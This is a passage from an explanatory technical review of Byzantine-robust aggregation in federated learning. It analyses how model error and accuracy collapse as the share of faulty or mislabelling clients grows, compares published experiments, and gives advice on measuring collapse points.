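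Below the limit, the factor grows steeply but without a jump. With 2,000 clients, it is 1 at 400 faulty clients, 2.25 at 450, about 12 at 490 and about 125 at 499.

Ruan and colleagues describe how such an error can arise during training. They imagine an aggregation rule that always makes the largest error its κ permits, in the same direction each time. Gradient descent with this rule behaves as if it were minimising a flatter loss with a different minimum. As the curvature of this loss approaches zero, its minimum moves further and further from the true minimum.

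Their proof uses two honest clients with an average loss of μx²/2, whose gradients differ from the average by δx + ε in opposite directions. The false loss then has curvature μ − √κδ. The published proof sets δ = √3Bμ/2 and ε = G/2, which leaves about 13% of the original curvature even at κB² = 1. The squared gradient at the false minimum therefore stays below about 14κG², although under the theorem, the error should grow without limit. Setting δ = √κB²μ and ε = G√(1 − κB²) repairs the example, because the curvature becomes μ(1 − κB²) and the squared gradient is exactly κG²/(1 − κB²).

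The growth near the limit is proven only for the worst case. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses the hardest problem in a class, and the one by Ruan and colleagues uses a rule designed to fail. A rule used in practice on real data may make smaller errors, or errors that partly cancel.

### Errors compound over rounds

A small change in one round's error can make a large difference after many rounds. The following one-dimensional example is made up to illustrate this.

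Suppose the honest clients' average loss is lowest at 0 and the current model is at x. Let G be 0, so that the standard deviation of the honest gradients is at most B times the size of their average. The rule's error can then be as large as √κB times the average gradient. If this error opposes the honest gradient in every round, the server receives only 1 − √κB of the correct step. With a learning rate times curvature of 0.5, each round multiplies the distance to the best model by

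1 − 0.5(1 − √κB).

The table uses 20 clients, B² = 2 and the smallest κ that any rule could have, f/(n − 2f).

| Faulty clients | Factor per round | Distance after 10 rounds | Distance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.15 | 0.000000006 |
| 4 | 0.908 | 0.38 | 0.00007 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.112 | 2.9 | 42,000 |

The distances are multiples of the starting distance. The factors for four and six faulty clients differ by only about 0.2, but after 100 rounds the model with four faulty clients has almost reached the optimum, while the model with six is 42,000 times as far from it as at the start. This difference grows with longer training.

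A similar change can happen without any new faults. With six faulty clients, reducing B² from 2 to 1 lowers the factor from 1.112 to 0.933, and the distance shrinks to about 0.001 of its starting value after 100 rounds. In the linear regression model of Toso and colleagues, doubling the batch size would roughly halve B².

The exponential growth depends on an error that grows with the honest gradient, and hence with the distance from the optimum. If gradients have a maximum size, the error per round has one too, and the model can drift away only at a steady rate. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse this case. They study how much the loss on any record can change when one honest client replaces a single training record, which limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data. For convex losses with gradients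 no longer than C, their upper bound after T rounds is

2γC²T(√κ + 1/((n − f)m)),

where γ is the learning rate and m is the number of records per client. The contribution of faulty clients grows in proportion to T. If the losses are strongly convex, the curvature keeps pulling the model back, and the bound does not grow with T at all.

Even errors too small to detect in a single round can add up. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) points out that faulty updates can stay within the normal noise of honest gradients and still share a direction over many rounds. Suppose the noise in each round has a standard deviation of 1 and the faulty clients add a constant bias of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the bias adds up to 10, about as large as the accumulated noise. After 10,000 rounds, the bias is 1,000, while the noise is only about 100.

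Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds leaves some error. According to Ruan and colleagues, this error is at least of order (f/n)σ², where f/n is the fraction of faulty clients and σ² is the noise in one client's gradient. The error rises steadily with f/n, so accumulated bias alone does not imply a sudden collapse.

Many rounds can also produce a sharp threshold when the server samples clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them faulty, and 500 rounds of training on handwritten characters. Training failed to converge when the server sampled fewer than a certain number of clients per round. By the same sampling formula as before, the chance that faulty clients make up at least half of the sample in at least one round is almost 100% with samples of 10, about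 43% with 20 and only 1.3% with 30. However, a single such round does not necessarily ruin the model.

### Some rules have to switch sides

Rules that rank or select updates can also change their output abruptly in a single round. As in the earlier proof that κ has a floor, a rule that withstands f̂ faults must return the shared value of any n − f̂ identical updates. So if 20 clients each send 0 or 1 and f̂ is 9, the output must be 0 when eleven clients send 0, and 1 when eleven send 1.

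When two clients change from 0 to 1, the rule's output moves from 0 to 1, while the plain average moves only from 0.45 to 0.55. Every rule that withstands nine faults out of 20 must make this jump.

A rule that has to withstand fewer faults can switch more gradually. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 4 outputs 0 when four clients send 1. Each additional client sending 1 raises the output by 1/12, until it reaches 1 at sixteen clients. In general, the requirement fixes the output only when at least n − f̂ clients agree, so a larger f̂ leaves fewer steps for the transition.

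With different data, the aggregate can switch when well under half of the clients are faulty. Suppose ten honest clients send 1, five honest clients send 0, and every faulty client sends −1. The average of the honest clients' values is 2/3.

| Faulty clients | Faulty fraction | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 25.0% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 28.6% | 0 |

Two more faulty clients are enough to reduce the median from a full step in the right direction to zero. If this happens in many coordinates, much of the model stops learning.

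Krum can switch to a value far outside the honest range. In the earlier example with 20 clients and f̂ = 9, it returns a wrong vector once ten clients send that same vector. With only nine such clients, it still returns an honest update if the honest updates lie close together.

Selection does not always cause a jump, particularly when a rule averages the updates it selects. When each update is a single number, *smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging* averages the set of n − f̂ updates with the smallest variance. Boudou and colleagues prove that this rule can discard an entire honest subgroup when at least a third of clients are faulty.

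For example, seven of 21 clients may be faulty, with the 14 honest clients split evenly between −1 and 1. If the faulty clients also send 1, the rule selects the fourteen 1s and discards every −1, so its output is 1 although the honest average is 0. If f̂ always equals f and the honest clients remain evenly split, the output rises gradually with the number of faulty clients, without a sudden jump at one third. It is 0.1 with one faulty client, 0.33 with three, 0.63 with five and 1 with seven.

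The switches in these examples follow from the rules' definitions. It is less clear whether they explain the collapse of a large model, since millions of coordinates may switch at different points and honest clients rarely form such tidy groups.

### Accuracy reacts late and then stops falling

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. An error in the model's parameters can therefore grow for some time before any prediction changes.

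Consider a model that labels patients as ill if a blood value exceeds a threshold. Half the patients are healthy, with values spread evenly from 10 to 20 units below the correct threshold. The other half are ill, with values spread evenly from 10 to 20 units above it. The table shows what happens when the model's threshold is too high.

| Error in the threshold | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
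| 5 | 25 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% |
| 12 | 144 | 90% |
| 15 | 225 | 75% |
| 20 | 400 | 50% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 50% |

The squared error grows throughout, but accuracy changes only between 10 and 20 units. Beyond 20 units, the model classifies everyone as healthy and is right half the time.

An error can compound for many rounds before accuracy reacts to it. In the earlier illustration with six faulty clients, the distance from the optimum doubles about every 6.5 rounds. If the blood-test threshold is 0.1 units off when the faults begin, the error takes about 43 rounds to reach 10 units, and accuracy stays at 100% until then. Accuracy then falls to 50% in fewer than seven rounds. An operator who watched only accuracy would see a sudden failure, although the error had been doubling at the same rate since the faults began.

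Accuracy certainly has these limits, but how much they sharpen an observed collapse depends on the data. If many patients had values close to the correct threshold, accuracy would begin to fall much sooner and would decline less steeply. A plot of the loss can help, because the loss may keep growing after accuracy has reached its floor. In a regression experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the final loss and the theoretical bound rose similarly on a logarithmic scale as the number of faulty clients grew. This similarity supports the first explanation, but final losses alone cannot establish how the error developed.

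### When the decline should be gradual

If each faulty client can do only a limited amount of damage, accuracy need not collapse at any particular fraction. Suppose the server uses a plain average and each faulty client always sends a gradient of size c in the same wrong direction. The honest gradients have size ax at distance x from the best model, so training settles where the two forces balance:

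(n − f)ax = fc, or x = (c/a) · f/(n − f).

With 20 clients, the factor f/(n − f) is 0.25 for four faulty clients, 0.67 for eight, 1 for ten and 1.5 for twelve. The error keeps rising, but it doesn't jump when half the clients are faulty. Boudou and colleagues find the same factor in their stability analysis when faulty clients follow the protocol but train on corrupted data. For arbitrary updates, the corresponding lower bound grows in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)). With 499 faulty clients out of 1,000, f/(n − f) is about 1 and √(f/(n − 2f)) is about 16.

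Accuracy can also fall only partway when a rule removes faulty values from most coordinates but not all, because the model may still learn something. This probably explains why the trimmed mean of Chen and colleagues kept an accuracy of 26% when f̂ was one too low, instead of falling to 10%.

Short training also makes the decline more gradual. The next table combines the blood-test example with the compounding errors described above, again with B² = 2. The model's threshold starts 100 units from the correct value, and there are enough clients for the faulty fraction to take almost any value.

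| Rounds | Accuracy starts to fall at | Accuracy reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.9% faulty | 16.5% faulty |
| 100 | 23.8% faulty | 24.2% faulty |
| 1,000 | 24.88% faulty | 24.92% faulty |

After ten rounds, some models that would eventually succeed are still too far from the optimum to classify patients correctly. Accuracy therefore starts to fall well before the theoretical limit of 25%, and the decline spans almost four percentage points. After 1,000 rounds, the decline spans only about 0.04 points, just below the limit.

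### A steep decline can look like a jump

In this example, accuracy after any fixed number of rounds is a continuous function of the faulty fraction. It becomes discontinuous only if training continues forever, when the distance goes to zero below 25% and grows without bound above it. If G is above zero, the final error instead rises continuously towards infinity as the faulty fraction approaches the limit from below.

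It is rarely possible to tell a steep decline from a jump in a plot of a real experiment, because the faulty fraction changes in large steps. When Allouah and colleagues added faulty clients to ten honest ones, the third raised the fraction to 23.1% and the fourth to 28.6%, so their plot has no measurements in between. In the blood-test example, the whole decline after 100 rounds happens as the faulty fraction rises by about 0.35 percentage points. Even with 200 clients, each client accounts for half a point, so measurements could miss the decline.

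Allouah and colleagues also reported the best result from each run in that experiment. If a model learned for a while and then diverged, the plot shows its early score, so the curve may show a milder decline than the final models' results would.

No published study seems to have measured these dynamics directly, for example by recording the rule's error, the honest clients' disagreement and the model's accuracy in every round as more clients fail. The closest is a one-parameter experiment by Ruan and colleagues with 20 clients, which fixed κ at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 and increased B². The final error grew with B², and it grew more for larger κ. However, the aggregation rule itself added the largest permitted error, with no faulty clients, and the experiment did not measure accuracy or the behaviour of a neural network.

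The experiment also stayed well below the theoretical limit. Its losses can satisfy the chosen conditions only if B² is below 7/3, so κB² cannot exceed about 0.47, even at κ = 0.2. At that point, the formula κG²/(1 − κB²) predicts less than twice the error at B = 0. The experiment therefore supports the predicted rise in error but cannot test what happens as κB² approaches 1.

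## At what fraction does accuracy collapse in experiments?

In some experiments accuracy has collapsed with only 10% of clients faulty, and in others it has not collapsed even with 40% faulty. The aggregation rule and the data explain part of this difference, but the kind of fault often matters more than either.

### One digit per client

The best-known collapse point, one quarter, comes from the MNIST experiment described earlier. Allouah and colleagues added sign-reversing clients to ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. The clients trained a logistic regression for 500 rounds on a tenth of MNIST. The server applied NNM and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

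The paper is inconsistent about where the four combinations failed. The main text puts the failure just above one quarter, which means at the fourth faulty client (28.6%), but the appendix puts it "even before having 1/4 Byzantines", which would mean at the third (23.1%).

The formula 1/(2 + B²) would predict a collapse in this range if B² were between 1.5 and 2.33. However, Allouah and colleagues do not report a value of B for MNIST, and their method of estimating it cannot test the formula because it considers only values that keep the tested fraction within the formula's limit. Inferring B² ≈ 2 from the observed collapse at about one quarter would not test the formula either, because some value of B fits any collapse point below one half.

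A rough calculation suggests an explanation that doesn't need B. Suppose each faulty client sends the honest average with its sign reversed. When every honest client has a different digit, the honest updates are far apart and their average is short. The faulty updates are then near the middle, closer to each honest update than most other honest updates are, so NNM includes all of them in every client's average. Each average contains ten updates, f of them faulty. If all honest updates were included equally often, the server would get (10 − 2f)/10 of the correct step, which is 40% with three faulty clients, 20% with four and 0% with five.

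This count predicts failure at one or two more faulty clients than the experiment found, but it ignores the bias from the honest updates that NNM leaves out. The count would also explain why four different rules failed together, since all of them used NNM. By the same count, a plain average would still get 43% of the correct step with four faulty clients. The experiment included neither a plain average nor a run without faulty clients, so its results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

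### Two hundred clients with wrong labels

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa and colleagues compared twelve methods under five kinds of fault. They used 200 clients, of which 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% were faulty, and averaged five runs for each setting. The clients trained a three-layer network on MNIST and a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

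A parameter q controls the heterogeneity. The clients form ten groups, one for each class, and a training example goes to the group of its own class with probability q. At q = 0.6, about 60% of a client's examples belong to one class and about 4% to each of the others. At q = 0.9, the shares are about 90% and 1%.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at q = 0.6 when the faulty clients trained on wrong labels.

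| Rule | 10% faulty | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 74% | 71% | 69% | 62% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 72% | 67% | 51% |
| Centred clipping | 72% | 66% | 60% | 40% |
| Plain average | 72% | 68% | 52% | 51% |
| Krum | 28% | 25% | 27% | 25% |

The trimmed mean's accuracy fell six percentage points as the fraction rose from 10% to 30%, and another 16 as it rose to 40%. Despite this steep decline, accuracy remained far above the 10% expected from guessing. At a fraction of 40%, the trimmed mean was no more accurate than the plain average, although the plain average's accuracy varied much more from run to run.

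Bulyan did best of these five, keeping 62% accuracy with 80 of the 200 clients faulty, even though its guarantee covers at most 49.

Greater heterogeneity made the trimmed mean's decline steeper on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. As the fraction of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%, accuracy on MNIST fell by 2 points at q = 0.6 and by 17 points at q = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 22 points at q = 0.6 but only 19 at q = 0.9, because at q = 0.9 it started from 62% instead of 73%.

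### A rule that fails on its own

Krum's accuracy in the table hardly depends on the number of faulty clients. It was already 28% when 10% of clients were faulty, so additional faulty clients did not cause the low accuracy. Krum uses the update of a single client, and most of that client's examples belong to one class. On MNIST at q = 0.9, Krum likewise scored 76% at both the lowest and highest fractions of faulty clients, while the trimmed mean fell from 89% to 71%, below Krum.

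Krum's results under another fault support this explanation. With 10% of clients faulty, Krum reached 89% accuracy on MNIST at q = 0.9 when the faulty clients shared a small bias within the normal variation of honest updates, compared with 76% when they had wrong labels. Krum probably chose faulty updates in the first case. They lie near the honest average, and a slightly biased average is more useful than the update of one client that has seen mostly one digit.

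The shared bias caused accuracy to collapse when more clients were faulty. Krum's accuracy was 27% when 30% of clients were faulty and 12% when 40% were.

Parsa and colleagues list no results without faulty clients, so their results with 10% faulty clients have to serve as the baseline. This makes it harder to tell how much of a rule's accuracy loss comes from the data alone.

### Sudden drops and slow declines

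The next table is for the same dataset and q, but the faulty clients sent inverted gradients. The last row is the method Parsa and colleagues propose, which learns a weight for each client during training.

| Rule | 10% faulty | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric median | 71% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| Centred clipping | 71% | 68% | 67% | 10% |
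| Trimmed mean | 71% | 67% | 59% | 42% |
| Learned weights | 74% | 73% | 72% | 70% |

Three rules fell from near-normal accuracy to chance between one tested fraction and the next, each at a different point. Accuracy under the trimmed mean declined gradually. An operator who tested centred clipping only up to 30% would have seen almost no warning of the drop that followed.

The paper describes such failures as divergence and reports an accuracy of exactly 10.00% for every run that diverged. A model that always chose the same class would score 10.00% on CIFAR-10, because all classes are equally common. The digits in MNIST are not quite equally common, yet the paper also reports exactly 10.00% for the MNIST runs that diverged. The figure may therefore be a placeholder for runs that produced no usable model.

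Training with the geometric median diverged at 30%, although the rule's breakdown point is 50%. This fits the earlier explanation that bounded errors can compound over many rounds, but a poor approximation of the geometric median could also have contributed.

Greater heterogeneity lowered the collapse point of some rules in these experiments. With 10% of clients faulty, the plain average's accuracy was 68% at q = 0.6 but 10% at q = 0.9, the more heterogeneous setting. On MNIST with 40% faulty clients, the geometric median reached 61% at q = 0.6 but diverged at q = 0.9. Centred clipping, however, collapsed between 30% and 40% faulty clients on CIFAR-10 at both values of q.

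Accuracy can collapse at a lower fraction of malicious clients on an easier dataset. At q = 0.6, centred clipping collapsed between 20% and 30% on MNIST, one tested step lower than on CIFAR-10. The clipping radius may suit one dataset better than the other.

### The same fraction under five faults

The results vary most across types of fault at a fixed fraction of faulty clients. This table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at q = 0.9 with 40% of clients faulty.

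| Rule | Wrong labels | Inverted gradients | Backdoor | Combination | Shared small bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 41% | 10% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| Trimmed mean | 43% | 38% | 53% | 51% | 10% |
| Geometric median | 42% | 10% | 59% | 10% | 22% |
| Centred clipping | 42% | 10% | 57% | 46% | 34% |
| Bulyan | 54% | 56% | 19% | 59% | 10% |
| Krum | 16% | 17% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Learned weights | 59% | 59% | 60% | 60% | 28% |

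Each of the six standard rules fell to about 10% accuracy under at least one fault. Their ranking also depended on the fault tested. The plain average, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping performed almost equally with wrong labels, but the trimmed mean did far better than the other three with inverted gradients and far worse with the shared bias.

The plain average did better than the trimmed mean under the shared bias, probably because trimming removes extreme honest values but keeps the faulty ones, which lie inside the range. The plain average also beat the learned weights, by five points here and by 14 points on MNIST in the same setting (84% to 70%). Parsa and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as on par with the strongest alternatives under this fault.

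The plain average's 56% accuracy in the backdoor column doesn't show that it withstood the backdoor. A backdoor makes a model misclassify only inputs that carry a particular mark, so ordinary accuracy can stay high even when the backdoor works.

### Tests that are too easy

Any experiment covers only some of the possible faults, so the worst-case collapse point may be lower than the measured one, but not higher. *Blades* (2022), a benchmark for robust federated learning, retested six aggregation rules against six faults on three datasets and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated robustness because their tests were too narrow. The damage from each fault depended on the dataset, the rule and the training algorithm.

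*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, argues that researchers have put much effort into robust rules and too little into realistic tests for clients with different data. The study recalibrated existing faults for such data and tested them on standard datasets divided among clients in several ways. It found that heterogeneity gives malicious clients more room to damage the model, and it warns that existing tests may create a false sense of security.

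Calibration matters because the squared error permitted by κ is proportional to the variance of the honest updates. If their standard deviation doubles because the clients' data differ more, the permitted squared error quadruples. A fault sized for IID data then causes less error than κ permits, so a rule may pass the test and still fail under a larger fault that is just as hard to detect.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library, partly addresses this. It can adjust the strength of some faults to the rule under test, and it runs every combination of faulty clients and heterogeneity against all the faults the user selects. It records the best accuracy the model reached during training under each fault, then reports the lowest of these values.

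In one example, ten honest clients with very different data trained alongside two faulty ones. The server combined clipping, NNM and the trimmed mean. This defense performed well under one of three faults and poorly under the other two, although only 17% of clients were faulty.

Like other measures based on the best accuracy during training, this one can hide a later divergence. An operator who has a clean test set and keeps the best model could still use the version saved before the divergence. Otherwise, the final accuracy is more relevant.

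Even broad comparisons may leave out the hardest settings. Allouah and colleagues ran experiments with 17 clients and tested extreme heterogeneity on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images. They used only milder levels on CIFAR-10 because it is harder to learn.

### Results beyond one half

A few recent methods report good accuracy when most clients are faulty. The limit of one half applies when the server has only the clients' messages, so these methods must use additional information or assumptions. For example, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, give the server a small set of clean data and report that their method remains robust with 90% of clients faulty and seven kinds of fault in every round. A rule without clean data could still collapse at one quarter.

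*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a method that compresses the updates to half their size. Its results are useful here because they include runs without faulty clients. A smaller α means more heterogeneous data. The faulty updates in the second row worked against the honest average.

| Faulty clients | IID data | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
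| None | 91% | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 83% | 83% | 70% | 67% |

Heterogeneity alone lowered accuracy by seven points. It also roughly doubled the accuracy loss from faulty clients, from eight points with IID data to 17 points at α = 0.2. The study tested each fault at only one fraction, so it doesn't locate a collapse point.

The number of clients can matter as well as the fraction that are faulty. *Bant* (2025) describes a related method that gives each client a trust score, and tests it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a larger image model. With 100 clients, each had less data, so honest clients' results were less representative. The method also gave faulty clients small scores above zero, and this became more noticeable as the number of clients grew.

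### Collapse points side by side

In the table below, accuracy has collapsed when its lead over random guessing is less than half of what it was at the lowest faulty fraction tested. For example, guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a rule that starts at 70% has a lead of 60 points and collapses when its accuracy falls below 40%. The logistic regression row instead uses the faulty fraction at which Allouah and colleagues found that training stopped converging. All other rows come from Parsa and colleagues.

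| Dataset and model | Heterogeneity | Rule | Fault | Observed collapse point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | One digit per client | Four rules with NNM | Reversed sign | About 25% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | q = 0.6 | Centred clipping | Inverted gradients | 20–30% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | q = 0.6 | Krum | Shared small bias | 30–40% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.9 | Plain average | Inverted gradients | 10% or lower |
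| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Plain average | Inverted gradients | 10–20% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Geometric median | Inverted gradients | 20–30% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Centred clipping | Inverted gradients | 30–40% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Centred clipping | Wrong labels | 30–40% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Bulyan | Backdoor | 30–40% |
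| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.9 | Plain average | Shared small bias | 30–40% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Trimmed mean | Wrong labels | None up to 40% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Trimmed mean | Inverted gradients | None up to 40% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | q = 0.6 | Krum | Wrong labels | Unclear, 28% accuracy from the start |

The ranges are wide because the grid has steps of ten percentage points. A wrong f̂ can also shift a collapse point, as in the earlier experiments where the trimmed mean failed near its trim level or rounding made its f̂ too small. The models in the table are small image classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to larger models or language models.

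### How to measure a collapse point

An experimenter should define collapse before seeing the results, because the definition can change the answer. If a loss of 20 percentage points counted as a collapse, both rows for the trimmed mean would change from "none up to 40%" to "30–40%". Centred clipping with wrong labels is borderline even under the definition above. At a fraction of 40%, its accuracy was 40.0%, just below the threshold of 41.2%, with a standard deviation of eight points.

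The experiment also needs suitable baselines, such as the one in *SABLE* (2023), which combines robust aggregation with encryption. The paper configures the rule for f faulty clients but runs it with none, then compares the result with a method that has no protection against faults. Any loss therefore comes from the method rather than from faulty clients. For Krum on CIFAR-10, such a run would show how much accuracy the rule loses on heterogeneous data alone.

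Accuracy can also fall because there are fewer honest clients. When 40% of 200 clients are faulty, 120 are honest, compared with 180 when 10% are faulty. Losing a third of the honest data can lower accuracy even if the rule removes every faulty update. Experimenters can measure this effect by training with only the 120 honest clients, or avoid it by keeping the honest clients fixed and adding faulty ones, as in the MNIST experiment with one digit per client.

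A report of the result should include f̂ and whether it changes with f. If f̂ always equals f, the experiment measures how well the rule can perform when the operator knows the number of faulty clients. If f̂ is fixed, the experiment measures a system that an operator might run, and a drop in accuracy just above f̂/n may be due to the choice of f̂ rather than the data.

The tested fractions should be closely spaced near the collapse but can be further apart elsewhere. If accuracy drops between 20% and 30%, the next run can use 25%, and each further run can halve the remaining interval. Three runs narrow it from ten percentage points to 1.25. Smaller steps require more clients. Steps of one percentage point near 25% require about 56 honest clients, far more than the ten in the MNIST experiment.

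At each fraction, the experimenter should try several kinds of fault, with sizes that suit the spread of the honest updates, and report the worst result. Averaging the runs for each fault before choosing the worst one helps prevent a single unlucky run from deciding the outcome. The experimenter should report both the final accuracy and the best accuracy during training.

Mean accuracy can hide a collapse that happens in only some runs. On MNIST at q = 0.6, with 40% of clients sharing a small bias, Bulyan's mean accuracy was 50% with a standard deviation of 34 points. Some runs must have ended far above 50% and others far below it, so the mean is a poor summary of a typical run. Reporting each run separately would show this difference.

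Five runs may also be too few near the threshold. If one run in five collapses on average, there is a 33% chance that five independent runs include no collapse. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1%.

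## Do broken clients cause the same collapse as malicious ones?

Broken clients usually do less harm than the theory allows for, because a breakdown point is defined by the worst updates that faulty clients could send. A clinic that mislabels some of its scans sends much milder updates, because its software still computes gradients from real images and only some of the labels are wrong.

A limit on how far faulty updates can stray can change the breakdown point. Suppose every faulty update lies within a distance A of the honest average. If f of n clients are faulty, the plain average of all updates is at most Af/n from the honest average. One faulty client in 20 can shift it by up to A/20, and ten can shift it by up to A/2. A single unlimited fault can ruin the plain average, but no number of these bounded faults can push it arbitrarily far, so it has no breakdown point against them.

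### Size, correlation and persistence

Whether faulty clients cause a collapse depends less on whether the faults are accidental than on whether they are bounded in size, correlated between clients, and persistent from round to round.

| Fault | Bounded? | Correlated between clients? | Persistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic mislabels its scans | Yes | No | Yes |
| A worn sensor adds random noise | Usually | No | The noise changes, the wear stays |
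| A memory error corrupts a number | No | No | Usually not |
| A software release confuses two units | Yes, but it can be huge | Yes | Until someone corrects it |
| Worst case in the theory | No | Yes | Yes |

Malicious faults can be bounded too. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a secure email system in which some users label spam as legitimate to weaken the spam filter. If they can change only the labels, their updates stay limited in size. But an accident can produce an enormous update. In the usual 32-bit number format, a memory error in a single bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

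How errors add up depends on how correlated and persistent they are. Suppose 25 of 100 clients are faulty, and each adds an error of length 1 to its update in every round. The table shows the typical total shift in the model after 400 rounds of plain averaging, if the step size is 1 and nothing pulls the model back.

| | New error each round | Same error every round |
|---|---|---|
| Different error for each client | 1 | 20 |
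| Same error for all faulty clients | 5 | 100 |

All four cases have the same number of faulty clients and the same size of error, but the largest shift is 100 times the smallest because independent errors mostly cancel out, while a shared and constant error never does.

### When the plain average has the better guarantee

Peng and colleagues analyse clients that follow the protocol exactly but may have any share of their labels wrong. They assume that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and bounded below, that the noise from random batches has limited variance, and that two distances are bounded at every model. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. Like G, it measures heterogeneity, but it uses the client farthest from the average instead of the variance. The second, A, is the largest distance between a faulty client's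 gradient and the average honest gradient.

For softmax regression, a simple classifier that assigns a probability to each class, they prove that A is bounded. For each class, an image's gradient is its pixel values multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This difference is always between -1 and 1. A wrong label can therefore change the gradient's direction, but it cannot make the gradient longer than twice the length of the pixel vector. They have no such proof for neural networks, but A stayed bounded in their experiments.

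After long training with momentum, the squared honest gradient under the plain average is at most a constant times (Af/n)². This holds for any faulty fraction below 100%. For a robust rule, the limit is the same constant times ρ²ξ², where ρ bounds the rule's error relative to the largest honest distance. As long as at most a third of the clients are faulty, ρ cannot be below f/(n − 2f). The plain average therefore has a better bound than every robust rule if

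A < ξ · n/(n − 2f).

With one faulty client among ten, A must be below 1.25ξ, and with three it must be below 2.5ξ.

If the clients' data are alike, ξ is close to zero but A is not, so the condition fails. If each client holds a single class, honest clients differ from the average about as much as a mislabelled one does. Peng and colleagues prove that A is then at most of the same order as ξ if the clients' images have similar pixel values. For nine honest clients and ten classes, their inequalities allow A to be about eight times ξ, but the values of A and ξ they measured were close.

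They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below (f/n)² · min(A², ξ²)/8 unless it knows which clients are faulty. If A is about as large as ξ, the plain average matches this lower bound up to a constant at every faulty fraction. The next table lists their bounds for this case, without constants. *FABA* is a rule that repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average.

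| Rule | Bound, with δ = f/n | δ = 10% | δ = 30% | δ = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² | 0.20ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 0.56ξ² | 20ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020ξ² | 9ξ² | none |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.10ξ² | 0.30ξ² | 0.45ξ² |

The bound on the trimmed mean's error grows without limit as δ approaches one half, but the error itself does not, contrary to what Peng and colleagues write. In each entry, the trimmed mean lies between the smallest and largest values it receives, so its error there cannot exceed the larger of A and ξ. The bound is unlimited because its proof also covers arbitrary updates, which mislabelled clients cannot send. The result is therefore strong evidence that the plain average is good in this setting, but weaker evidence that the trimmed mean is bad.

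### What happened with mislabelled digits

Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten clients, one of which had mislabelled data. They varied the share of wrong labels and a parameter β, where a smaller β means more heterogeneous data. *LFighter*, a defence designed for wrong labels, groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

| β | Wrong labels at the faulty client | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
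|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 94% | 94% | 81% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83% | 82% | 74% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85% | 83% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 95% | 92% | 87% | 87% | 80% |

When clients had similar data, the choice of aggregation rule hardly mattered. When their data differed most, the plain average did best, as the theory predicts. But at β = 0.1 and β = 0.03, where the data were already very uneven, LFighter was about 11 points more accurate than the plain average.

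No client in the last row is faulty, yet the trimmed mean still scored more than 14 points below the plain average. If one client has nearly all the examples of a digit, trimming can drop its extreme values as if they were faults. Much of the plain average's advantage therefore comes from keeping unusual honest clients and doesn't depend on faults.

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two and three mislabelled clients out of ten, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell under every rule with more mislabelled clients, but the plain average generally stayed ahead when each client held one class. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because with three mislabelled clients, the honest clients had no examples of three of the ten classes. Even a rule that removed every faulty update could reach only about 70% accuracy. The experiment stopped at 30% mislabelled clients, well below the range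 where the bounds differ most.

Peng and colleagues cite a study by Shejwalkar and others (2022) in which the plain average also held up in large production systems, though fewer than 0.1% of clients were faulty. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, the plain average matched the trimmed mean when 40% of clients had wrong labels.

### From one broken client to all but one

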